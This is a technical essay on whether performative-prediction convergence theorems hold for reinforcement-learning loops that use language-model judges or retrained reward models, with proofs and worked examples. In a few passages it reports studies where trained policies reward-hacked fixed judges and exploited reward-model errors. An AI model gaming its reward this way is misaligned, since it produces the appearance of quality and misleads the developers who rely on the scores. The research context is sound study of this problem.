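# Do Language-Model Judges Satisfy the Assumptions of Performative Convergence Theorems?

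## The convergence theorems and what they assume

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use judges in reinforcement learning, where the score serves as the reward. The model in training (the policy) writes responses to prompts, the judge scores them against written criteria (the rubric), and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score highly. Mathematically, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and its parameters θ, a long vector of numbers, determine that distribution.

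The judge often changes during training too. A developer who finds that the policy has learned to win points with length or flattery may tighten the rubric, switch to a newer model as judge, or retrain the judge on the policy's latest outputs. The policy then adapts to the revised judge, and the developer inspects the new outputs and repeats the process. A round is one pass of deploying a policy, collecting judged data and updating the policy. Over many rounds, the revisions might shrink until the policy and judge both stop changing. Or both might keep changing indefinitely, with the policy returning every few rounds to a habit that an earlier revision had removed.

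The most developed theory of whether such a loop settles is performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data on which they are later retrained. Its early examples were credit scores and traffic forecasts, not language models. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely, while an app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and fills it with cars. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described and so defeat itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and in parallel Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If both lie between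 0 and 1, a continuous curve of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal on which the two are equal. This argument shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps revising would reach it.

### Repeated retraining and its resting points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and found conditions under which repeated revision converges. In the paper's setting, z is one piece of data, consisting of a person's features and an outcome such as a loan default, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss over a distribution of data that the model does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a distribution map, a function D that takes the deployed parameters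 θ and returns the distribution D(θ) of the resulting data. The definition doesn't specify how deployment changes the data, so D can describe borrowers gaming a credit model or drivers crowding a recommended road.

In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the best model for those data, and deploys that one next:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θₜ) is the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

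A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its own deployment produces returns the same model, so that θₛ = G(θₛ). No other model has a lower loss on that data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that the candidate itself would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because a stable model has to outperform other models only on its own data. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can check stability by retraining on a model's own data and seeing whether the same model results, but certifying an optimum also requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

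### Three conditions on the loop

The convergence theorem depends on three inequalities, each limiting how fast one quantity can change relative to another. Their common idea is the Lipschitz condition. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b, meaning that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input.

Applying this idea to the distribution map requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, turning a coin that lands heads 70% of the time into one that lands heads 75% of the time means moving 0.05 of probability a distance of 1, so the two coins are 0.05 apart. The proof uses an equivalent definition, in which W₁(P, Q) is the largest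 gap between the average of g under P and the average of g under Q, over all functions g with Lipschitz constant 1.

The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. When ε = 0, deployment does not change the data, and the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning.

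The other two conditions concern the loss. Write ∇ℓ(z; θ) for its gradient, the vector that records how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. The loss is β-smooth if the gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters, and also by at most β per unit change in the data:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

A loss with a kink fails this condition, because its gradient jumps at the kink. Finally, the loss is γ-strongly convex if, for all θ, θ′ and z,

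ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

In words, the loss lies above each of its tangent planes by at least a quadratic with curvature γ. Ordinary convexity, the case γ = 0, allows linear slopes and flat regions at the minimum, both of which strong convexity (γ > 0) rules out.

### The theorem and its proof

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if a β-smooth and γ-strongly convex loss meets an ε-sensitive distribution map, and if ε is below γ/β, then there is exactly one stable model and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. The ratio ρ = εβ/γ, the contraction factor, also sets the speed:

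‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

With ρ = 0.2, three rounds are enough to reduce the model's distance from the stable point to less than a hundredth of its original value. The same bound gives 44 rounds for ρ = 0.9 and 459 for ρ = 0.99. A loop can therefore satisfy the theorem's assumptions and still converge too slowly to be practical.

The proof has two steps. Let θ and θ′ be two deployed models, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models produced by retraining on their respective data.

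The first step bounds how much a shift in the data can change the average gradient of the loss. For a fixed candidate model φ, smoothness implies that the gradient's component in any direction is a β-Lipschitz function of z. The averages of such a function over D(θ) and D(θ′) differ by at most β times the W₁ distance between the two distributions, and sensitivity caps that distance at ε‖θ − θ′‖. The average gradients at φ therefore differ by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.

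In the second step, curvature converts this tilt into a displacement. The average gradient over D(θ′) is zero at G(θ′), because G(θ′) minimises that loss. (Where the minimum lies at the edge of the permitted range, a one-sided version of the same condition does the job.) By the first step, then, the average gradient over the other distribution, D(θ), has length at most βε‖θ − θ′‖ at this same point G(θ′). Strong convexity makes that gradient grow by at least γ for every unit of distance from its own minimiser G(θ), so its length at G(θ′) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Combining the two bounds and dividing by γ gives

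‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, retraining shrinks all distances by at least a constant factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version of the proof uses only smoothness in the data. Smoothness in the parameters matters when the developer takes gradient steps instead of solving each round exactly. The threshold also does not depend on the choice of units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that doubling the scale of θ halves both the sensitivity and the smoothness in the data and divides the curvature by four, so ρ does not change.

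### A coin that responds to its forecaster

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends on the model's prediction. A feature x is +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx. The μx term doesn't depend on the model, and εθx is the coin's response to the model. The model estimates the probability of heads as 1/2 + θx and is trained to minimize squared error. On data collected under a deployed θₜ, the best estimate is the coin's actual probability under θₜ, so retraining follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

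With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The distance to that value shrinks fivefold each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. For this loss β = γ = 2, so ρ = ε = 0.2, and the theorem's bound matches the observed rate exactly.

The performative optimum is a different point, μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. When x = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.833, while the true frequency is 0.767. Although it is overconfident, its expected loss is lower (0.1833 against 0.1875) because its higher prediction moves the coin further from even odds, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the loss: learning, which means fitting the current data, and steering, which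 means moving the data to where they are easier to fit. Repeated retraining uses only learning, since every round takes the current data as given.

A loop can converge to a model that is not optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. For the coin, this bound is 0.4 and the actual gap is 0.083. Weak feedback and strong curvature therefore make the loop converge and also keep its limit near the optimum. Finding the optimum directly is harder, because the loss of a model on the data it induces can be a concave function of θ even when ε is below γ/β.

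### What a violated condition does and does not show

The convergence guarantee needs all three conditions. For each one, Perdomo and colleagues construct a problem that violates only that condition and on which retraining fails to converge.

Their example without strong convexity has the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and data that always equal y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best response to any positive y is θ = −1 and the best response to any negative y is θ = 1. A stable model exists at θ = 0, but a developer who starts anywhere else and keeps retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever. This happens for any positive ε, so even very weak feedback from the model to the data prevents convergence, whereas in a static problem a lack of curvature usually just slows convergence.

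The problem without smoothness adds a kinked term, C·max(−1, yθ) with a large constant C, to a shallow quadratic centred on θ = 1, and again sets y = εθ. With ε = 0.1 and a start at 2, retraining gives −5, then 2, then −5 again. The gradient of the kinked term does not fade as the model nears the point where that term levels off, so a modest change in the data moves the minimiser from one end of the range to the other.

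The third problem has a smooth and strongly convex loss, the squared error (y − θ)², but the outcome y = 1 + εθ can depend too strongly on the parameter. Since β = γ, the threshold γ/β is 1, and retraining follows θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ. At ε = 1 the parameter rises by 1 in every round and no stable model exists. At ε = 1.5 a stable model exists at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and keeps growing without limit. Retraining converges below the threshold but fails at it, so no threshold larger than γ/β can hold for every problem.

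These constructions are easy to over-read. Perdomo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient, and "necessary" there applies to the class of problems as a whole. If one drops a condition, the enlarged class contains some problem on which retraining fails. A particular problem may violate the condition and converge all the same. Consider a squared loss with θ between 0 and 1, and data that equal 0 whenever θ is below 0.9 and equal 0.5 otherwise. The data jump at 0.9, so no finite ε exists and the theorem is silent. Retraining from θ = 1 nevertheless gives 0.5, then 0, and stays there. (A jump in a worse place can leave a loop with no stable point at all.)

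Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator from the records of 18,357 borrowers, who could change three of their ten features in response to the bank's model. Retraining converged in a few rounds at low sensitivity and failed to converge at high sensitivity, as the theory predicts. When the bank took single gradient steps instead, the runs at lower sensitivities converged even though none of the sensitivities tested met the paper's condition for guaranteed convergence with that method. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, simulated a similar credit problem with sensitivity far above the threshold. Plain retraining oscillated wildly, but a variant that penalised each new model for its distance from the previous one found the stable point over a range of penalties. They left the theoretical explanation open.

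If a judge violates one of the conditions, the proof of convergence no longer applies, but the loop may still settle. Showing that it fails to settle requires evidence about the loop itself. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee, that a stable point exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large, and the parameters range over a closed and bounded set. As in 1954, the existence of a stable point does not imply that the loop will reach it.

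### The same model must meet the same response

One further assumption seldom appears in the list because the notation implies it. Writing the data as D(θ) means that they depend only on θ. Perdomo and colleagues note, in the causal inference paragraph of their related work, that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the map from θ to the data stateless. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that the environment reacts to each model as if no model had been deployed before it.

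The assumption excludes drift and memory. Drift is change in the data that has nothing to do with the model. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao separate it from feedback at the outset and treat feedback alone. Memory means that the response to today's model depends on which models came before. For example, borrowers who have learned to game one credit model will still have that knowledge when the bank switches models, even if it goes back to one it used two years ago.

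The last step of the proof needs a fixed map. The two-step argument still holds within a single round, since it only compares two models under one map. But Banach's theorem concerns repeated application of the same function G, and G changes if the map changes between rounds. In the coin example, if something outside the loop raises μ from 0.2 to 0.28 after the model has settled at 0.25, the stable value becomes 0.35, and retraining moves the model to 0.33 and then 0.346. The constants ε, β and γ still meet the theorem's condition, and ρ is still 0.2, but the stable point has moved.

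The damage this does depends on how far the stable point moves. Suppose that every round's map satisfies the theorem with the same ρ, and that the stable point shifts by at most Δ from one round to the next. A round of retraining multiplies the distance to the old stable point by at most ρ, and the shift then adds at most Δ, so the distance dₜ to the current stable point obeys dₜ₊₁ ≤ ρdₜ + Δ. In the long run, this distance is at most Δ/(1 − ρ), which is 1.25Δ when ρ is 0.2 and 10Δ when ρ is 0.9. A weaker guarantee therefore still holds, in which the model stays within a bounded distance of the stable point but may never converge.

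Researchers have extended this to more realistic algorithms. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) lets the data depend on both the time and the current decision, assumes a condition like ρ < 1 at every moment, and analyses a gradient method that tracks the sequence of equilibria. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work in which the environment carries a state from one deployment to the next and retraining converges under a broader notion of sensitivity. In both cases the developer must know something extra, such as how fast the target moves or how the environment's state evolves.

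### Learning from samples

Repeated retraining as described so far needs the entire distribution D(θₜ) in each round, but a developer has only a finite batch of data. Perdomo and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but they require ε to be below γ/(2β) and the number of samples per round to grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Even then, the loop converges only to a neighbourhood of the stable point.

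Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed that cost by analysing stochastic gradient descent, the basic algorithm of modern machine learning. In each step the learner draws a single data point z from D(θₖ), moves the parameters a short way against the gradient at that point, and deploys the result at once:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇ℓ(z; θₖ).

Here ηₖ is the step size, which has to shrink on a suitable schedule. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, ε is below γ/β, and the noise in the gradients is bounded, the expected squared distance to the stable point after k steps is at most

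M / ((γ − εβ)²k),

where M depends on the noise and on the starting distance. The error thus falls in proportion to 1/T after T steps, the same rate that stochastic gradient descent achieves on a fixed distribution. The feedback shows up only in the constant. Where the classical bound has the curvature γ, this one has γ − εβ, or γ(1 − ρ), which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the effective strong convexity of the problem. At ρ = 0.9 a tenth of the curvature remains, and because the bound contains its square, the learner may need a hundred times as many noisy samples for the same accuracy.

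Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain why the rate still holds. If the learner could sample from D(θₛ), the data at the stable point, finding θₛ would be an ordinary problem with a fixed distribution. The real learner samples from D(θₖ), so its gradients are biased, but by the first step of the proof above, the bias is at most εβ times the distance from the stable point and shrinks as the learner approaches. Strong convexity also limits the bias to ρ times the length of the gradient under D(θₛ), so for ρ below 1 the average update stays within 90 degrees of the ideal one. The angle is at most 37 degrees at ρ = 0.6 and 82 degrees at ρ = 0.99. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao use this argument to extend guarantees for several other standard algorithms, including accelerated methods, though the accelerated ones tolerate less feedback.

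Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare greedy deployment, in which the learner deploys its model after every step, with lazy deployment, in which it takes many steps on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. A developer who revises the judge only after a thousand policy updates is closer to the lazy scheme. Both schemes converge when ρ is below 1. To cut the squared error by a factor of 100, greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many samples and deployments. One lazy schedule, which lengthens the interval between deployments with the square of the round number, needs about 10 times as many deployments and about 1,000 times as many samples.

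In the experiments, greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment under strong feedback. One test on the credit simulator set ε to 100, far above γ/β, which was about 0.01. Lazy deployment clearly outperformed greedy deployment in that test, and it approached the stable point faster when the intervals between deployments were longer. The test used a single simulator, and the theory gives no guarantee when ε is this far above γ/β. Still, the result suggests that the timing of a judge's revisions matters as well as their size.

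### The assumptions to test

For the theorems to apply, a training loop with a language-model judge must meet five assumptions. The sensitivity ε must be less than γ/β, where γ is the curvature of the learner's loss and β is its smoothness, so a judge with a finite ε may still fail this condition if the loss has too little curvature.

| Assumption | Mathematical form | What it asks of the loop |
|---|---|---|
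| Sensitivity | W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, with ε < γ/β | A small change in the policy causes a proportionately small change in the judged data |
| Fixed map | D depends on θ alone | The same policy, deployed at two different times, yields the same distribution of judged data |
| Smoothness | The gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant β in θ and in z | The training signal changes gradually, without jumps |
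| Strong convexity | The loss has curvature of at least γ > 0 in θ | Each round's training problem has a single, well-defined best policy |
| Bounded noise | The variance of the sampled gradient stays below a fixed limit | Individual scores scatter around their average by a limited amount |

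## How a training loop with a language-model judge fits the theorems

To apply the theorems to a judge loop, we must first decide which part of the loop is the learner and which is the environment that responds. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the distribution map is broad enough to cover many other fields of machine learning. It fits a judge loop in three ways, because the learner can be the policy, the reward model, or a single network that does both jobs. The same judge can have zero sensitivity under one of these assignments and a large sensitivity under another.

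### Who learns and who responds

A reward model is a judge that the developer retrains on preference data, meaning records of which of two responses is better. When the reward model is the learner, its parameters w take the place of θ in the theorems.

| Learner | Parameters | Data that a deployment produces | Loss | What a high sensitivity means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | θ | Prompts, the policy's responses, the judge's scores | Negative score plus a penalty for drift, or a fit to a judged batch | A small policy update moves the responses or their scores a long way |
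| The reward model | w | Responses from a policy trained against the reward model, with preference labels | Prediction error on the labels | A small change in the reward model makes the retrained policy write very different responses |
| One network in both roles | θ | Prompts, responses and scores, the last two from the same network | A fit to the network's own verdicts | A small update moves what the network writes, how it grades, or both |

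When the policy is the learner, the judge is part of the environment. Developers usually train the policy to maximise its average score minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a fixed reference model. This objective averages over the candidate policy's own responses, whereas the loss in the theorems averages over data that an earlier model produced. There are two ways to reconcile the objective with the loss.

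One is to recompute the responses for every candidate and to count only the scores as the environment's contribution. The environment is then a reward map, the function from the deployed policy to the scores that the judge gives each possible response. Its constant is the reward sensitivity ε_r, the largest change in any response's score per unit change in the policy, with the policy change measured as the summed absolute change in probabilities. (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar constant in a different norm.)

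The other way is to hold the batch fixed, as in Online IPO (identity preference optimisation), which *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) analyses. The current policy writes pairs of responses, and a human or a judge picks a winner from each pair. The training step uses a squared-error loss to move the policy's log-odds between the two responses towards a target that depends on the verdict. The gradient treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the method resembles repeated retraining with one gradient step per round. Everything in the batch, including the responses, now counts as data, and the relevant constant is the ordinary sensitivity ε.

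A developer who wants to know whether the judge itself will settle can treat the reward model as the learner. Deploying a reward model means training a policy against its scores, collecting the policy's responses and labelling them, as in the loop that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) study in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The theorems require the data distribution D to depend only on the deployed model's parameters w. If every round of policy training restarts from the same initial model, the resulting policy depends only on w, apart from randomness in training. If each round continues from the previous policy, the result also depends on earlier reward models, so D is no longer a function of w alone.

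Published work differs on whether the policy or the reward model moves first. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy commits to a move and the reward model responds. They describe this as performative prediction with the policy as the deployed model, and list several papers that use the reverse order. They leave for future work the case in which the policy and reward model share parameters, as in self-rewarding language models, which grade their own responses. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) also finds performative feedback in self-evolving language-model systems, where a deployed model shapes the data for its own retraining.

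Suppose a judge gives 9 points to one answer and 3 to another that differs only by a comma. If the policy is the learner, this inconsistency doesn't affect the reward sensitivity as long as both scores stay the same when the policy changes. If the reward model is the learner, ε depends on how much the policy's responses shift after retraining, so even a perfectly consistent reward model can have a large ε. If one network is both the policy and the judge, an update that changes its answers can also change the scores it gives.

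### A frozen judge

In the simplest loop, the judge is frozen, with the same model version, rubric and settings throughout training. Each response then gets the same score, or the same distribution of scores, whichever policy the developer deploys. The reward map is therefore constant and the reward sensitivity is exactly zero, even if the scores are erratic or rewording the judge's instructions could change them.

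When the reward sensitivity is zero, the loop is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. If the developer could solve the penalised problem exactly, the first round would produce the final policy and the second would return it unchanged. Real training takes small steps, so the policy keeps changing for a long time even though the judge does not.

The data do change, though. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes distribution maps that can change the inputs from those that change only the outcome for a given input, a restriction known as outcome performativity. The coin in the previous section meets this restriction, since the distribution of the feature x is fixed and only the chance of heads depends on the model. A frozen judge is the opposite case, because the policy's responses change while the score of any given response stays the same.

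In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from the fixed judge that trained it. When a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, evaluated the policies, those trained by judges that did not reason before scoring showed severe reward hacking (high scores without matching quality). Policies trained by reasoning judges built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B improved steadily, fairly slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The reward sensitivity was zero in all of these runs, including those with reward hacking, so a constant reward map does not guarantee the quality of the policy that training reaches.

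*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested how accurate a fixed judge stays as its inputs drift. In each run, the judge scored 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a policy that was still in training, and its probabilities were compared with an answer key. The mean squared error of those probabilities (the Brier score) was 0.077, against 0.106 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between average reward and true accuracy also stayed flat over training. The judge stayed accurate despite the drift in this experiment, but a constant reward map does not by itself ensure that.

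### A bound on how fast the data move

For a method that trains on judged batches with a frozen judge, the distribution of prompts, responses and scores has a finite sensitivity if the policy samples its responses at random and its probabilities change smoothly with θ. The derivation below combines standard facts and is not a published theorem about judges.

Let a data point be z = (x, y, s), where x is a prompt from a fixed distribution, y is the policy's sampled response to x, and s is the judge's score. The total-variation distance (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

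Suppose two policies, with parameters θ and θ′, receive prompts from the same distribution, and the same judge scores their responses by the same rule. Applying the same random process to two distributions cannot increase the total-variation distance between them, so the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most the average, over prompts, of the distance between the two policies' response distributions.

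As the parameters move in a straight line from θ to θ′, the policy's probability π(y|x) of giving response y to prompt x changes at a rate of at most ‖∇π(y|x)‖ per unit of movement. This bound equals π(y|x)·‖∇log π(y|x)‖, so summing it over all responses gives the expected norm of the gradient of the log-probability. If G is an upper bound on that expected norm for every prompt and every θ, then the summed absolute change in the response probabilities is at most G‖θ − θ′‖, and the total-variation distance is at most half of that.

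Finally, let R be the diameter of the data space, the largest distance between any two data points. To turn one distribution into another, one has to move only the share of probability on which they differ, and no part of it has to travel further than R. Hence

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ R · TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (RG/2)‖θ − θ′‖,

which means that ε ≤ RG/2.

The judge's scores affect this bound only through R, so the bound would be the same if the judge had set each response's score in advance by a coin toss. Averaging over randomly sampled responses smooths out the jumps in score between neighbouring responses.

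A policy that chooses between two answers shows that the bound can be tight. Suppose the policy picks answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and any two different data points are a distance of 1 apart, so R = 1. The probability of A changes by at most 0.25 per unit of θ. The expected norm of the gradient is at most G = 0.5, so RG/2 is also 0.25.

Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, used this smoothing long before anyone trained against language-model judges. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues explained that if an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can switch the action, which they described as a key obstacle to proving convergence. If the agent instead draws actions from a parameterised distribution,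 small changes in θ can cause only small changes in the policy and in the states it visits.

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, define a class of smoothing policies by bounds on the gradient of the log-probability, including the expected norm that G bounds. They prove that expected total reward under these policies is a smooth function of θ, with a constant that depends on the rewards only through their largest absolute value. Work on language models and RLHF also relates changes in a policy's parameters to changes in its probabilities. Tiapkin and colleagues assume that the summed change in the probabilities is at most a constant, which they also write G, times the change in the parameters. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, bound the sum over actions of ‖∇π‖,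 which equals the expected norm of the gradient of the log-probability.

### How large the bound is

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a response of T tokens is a sum of T terms. Adding up the norms of their gradients would let G grow in proportion to T. A tighter bound uses the fact that, given the earlier tokens, the expected gradient of the next token's log-probability is zero. The products between different tokens' gradients therefore average to zero, so the expected squared norm for the whole response is the sum of the tokens' expected squared norms. Papini and colleagues use this argument to bound the variance of a gradient estimate. If each token's expected squared norm is at most 1, the expected norm for the whole response is at most √T.

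For T = 1000, this gives G ≤ 31.6 and, with R = 1, a sensitivity of at most about 16. The cruder sum would give a sensitivity bound of 500. The per-token bound of 1 is only illustrative, since a real network's gradient norms depend on its architecture and parameter scale.

A sensitivity bound of 16 is finite but far too large to establish convergence. A contraction factor below 1 would require the curvature γ to be more than 16 times β, the smoothness of the loss in the data. When all distinct data points are a distance of 1 apart, this smoothness is the largest gap between the loss gradients at any two data points. In the theorem as Perdomo and colleagues state it, β also caps the curvature in θ, so γ can never exceed β and the requirement cannot be met.

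It does not establish the opposite either, because 16 is an upper limit and the true sensitivity may be much smaller. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for any two policies more than about 0.06 apart in θ. Sensitivity also measures how much the data change, and the data can change without changing the model fitted to them. Suppose long answers score 1 and short answers score 0. A model that predicts one number for all answers, fitted by squared error, predicts the share of long answers in its data, so its prediction changes whenever that share does. A model that fits a separate number for each kind of answer learns 1 and 0 from any mix that contains both.

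Gauthier and colleagues' experiments on small neural networks are consistent with this account. The reward model was the learner, and the true quality function never changed, but the policy kept shifting the responses the reward model trained on. The loop was most likely to go wrong when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality function, and a larger reward model often did substantially better.

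### Greedy decoding and truncated sampling

The derivation depends on random sampling. Under greedy decoding, a language model always outputs its most probable next token, so in the two-answer example it picks A whenever θ is positive and B whenever θ is negative. Moving θ from −0.001 to 0.001 raises the sampled probability of A by only 0.0005, but under greedy decoding it changes the answer from always B to always A. An arbitrarily small change in θ can therefore move the data distribution by a distance of 1, so no finite ε exists.

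Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, connects the two cases. Papini and colleagues study a softmax policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exponentials of scores. When the scores are linear in features of norm at most 1, they bound the expected gradient norm by 2 divided by the temperature. The bound is 2 at a temperature of 1 and 20 at 0.1, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

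Reinforcement learning normally samples at a positive temperature, since the policy has to try different responses to learn. But if a developer checks the policy's greedy responses between rounds and revises the rubric based on them, a tiny update to the policy can lead to a different rubric.

Some sampling methods also drop unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the 50 most probable. When the 51st token overtakes the 50th, its probability jumps from zero to a positive value. The jump is usually small, but it does not shrink with the parameter change, so no finite ε exists here either. Gauthier and colleagues assume that every response has positive probability, which softmax sampling without such a cutoff guarantees.

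How the judge decodes does not matter in this argument as long as the judge is frozen. A frozen judge that decodes greedily is a fixed function from responses to scores, and the derivation works for any fixed function.

### A judge that depends on the policy

The scoring rule is no longer the same for two policies if the judge's instructions, reference answers or comparison outputs depend on the policy. The total distance between the data distributions then has two parts, one from the change in responses and one from the change in the scores of the same responses. If the reward sensitivity is finite, and if a difference in scores counts at face value in the distance between data points, the second part is at most ε_r times the summed change in probabilities. This gives

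ε ≤ G(R/2 + ε_r).

Comparison outputs are the easiest case to bound. Many judges pick the better of two responses, and the second response may come from the policy in training. A response's reward is then its average win rate against the current policy. Each win probability lies between 0 and 1, so a shift in the policy can change this average by at most half the summed absolute change in the policy's response probabilities, and ε_r is at most 1/2. Tiapkin and colleagues analyse this kind of self-play and find that the changing opponent adds a term to the error. To control it, their convergence proof requires a sufficiently large KL penalty weight and, when gradients are noisy, batches that grow over training.

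The reward sensitivity ε_r also depends on whether each data point includes the comparison response, so the same loop may have an ε_r of zero in one paper and 1/2 in another. If it does, the scoring rule is fixed again and ε_r returns to zero. The policy then supplies two responses per data point, which at most doubles the total-variation distance, so the bound becomes ε ≤ RG.

A developer who reads the policy's outputs and adds a criterion to the rubric faces no comparable limit. This decision is discrete and could change the scores of many responses at once.

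A retrained reward model lies between these cases. If its training loss is strongly convex, the two-step argument from the convergence proof bounds how far its parameters w move when the policy changes. Let B be the largest gradient norm of that loss on any single example, and let L be the fastest rate at which any score can change with w. Then ε_r is at most LB divided by the curvature of the loss. Gauthier and colleagues derive an exact expression for the parameter shift, a weighted average of each response's influence on the reward model's parameters. They acknowledge that their strong-convexity assumption does not hold globally for large neural reward models.

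Standard training ignores this response because each policy update treats the current reward model as fixed, so in the previous section's terms, the policy learns but does not steer. Gauthier and colleagues show that the policy can then exploit the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce those errors, a failure they call alignment collapse. They tested a correction on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark and another model to compare the answers blind. The corrected policy won 63% of decided comparisons against standard training when the correction had access to the source of the true preferences, and 55% when it had to estimate the reward model's errors from successive versions of that model.

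### The same argument with other learners

The smoothing argument also applies when the reward model is the learner, with the weight τ on the KL penalty acting as the temperature. If the developer trains the policy to its optimum in each round, the policy's probability of a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(score/τ). The gradient of the log of the policy's probability with respect to w has an expected norm of at most L/τ. If each data point contains one response from the policy, the sensitivity is at most RL/(2τ).

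Freezing the source of preference labels doesn't make this sensitivity zero, because retraining the policy still changes which responses receive labels. A weak penalty makes the bound very large. With the weight of 10⁻⁴ that Wolf and colleagues use, the factor 1/(2τ) is 5,000. But their policies train for a limited number of steps and may stop well short of the optimum, so the actual movement could be much smaller than the bound allows.

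When a single network both writes and grades, the response and the verdict form one long sample from the same parameters. A 1,000-token response followed by a 500-token written verdict has an expected gradient norm of at most √1500, or 38.7, under the same per-token bound as before. With R = 1, this gives a sensitivity of at most about 19, slightly more than for a frozen judge. Unlike with a frozen judge, the bound also requires the verdict to be sampled. If the network samples its responses but grades them greedily, a tiny update can flip the grade of an unchanged response, so a finite ε is no longer guaranteed.

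## Prompt sensitivity and the sensitivity constant

Papers on language-model judges often report that judges are "sensitive", but they rarely mean the theorem's ε. Some measure how much rewording the judge's instructions changes a response's score (instruction sensitivity), and others measure how much rewording or reformatting the response changes its score (response sensitivity). The theorem's ε measures how much the data differ between two nearby policies, and the reward sensitivity ε_r measures how much the same response's score differs under those two policies. A judge can be highly sensitive to both kinds of rewording and still have an ε_r of zero, because neither involves a second policy.

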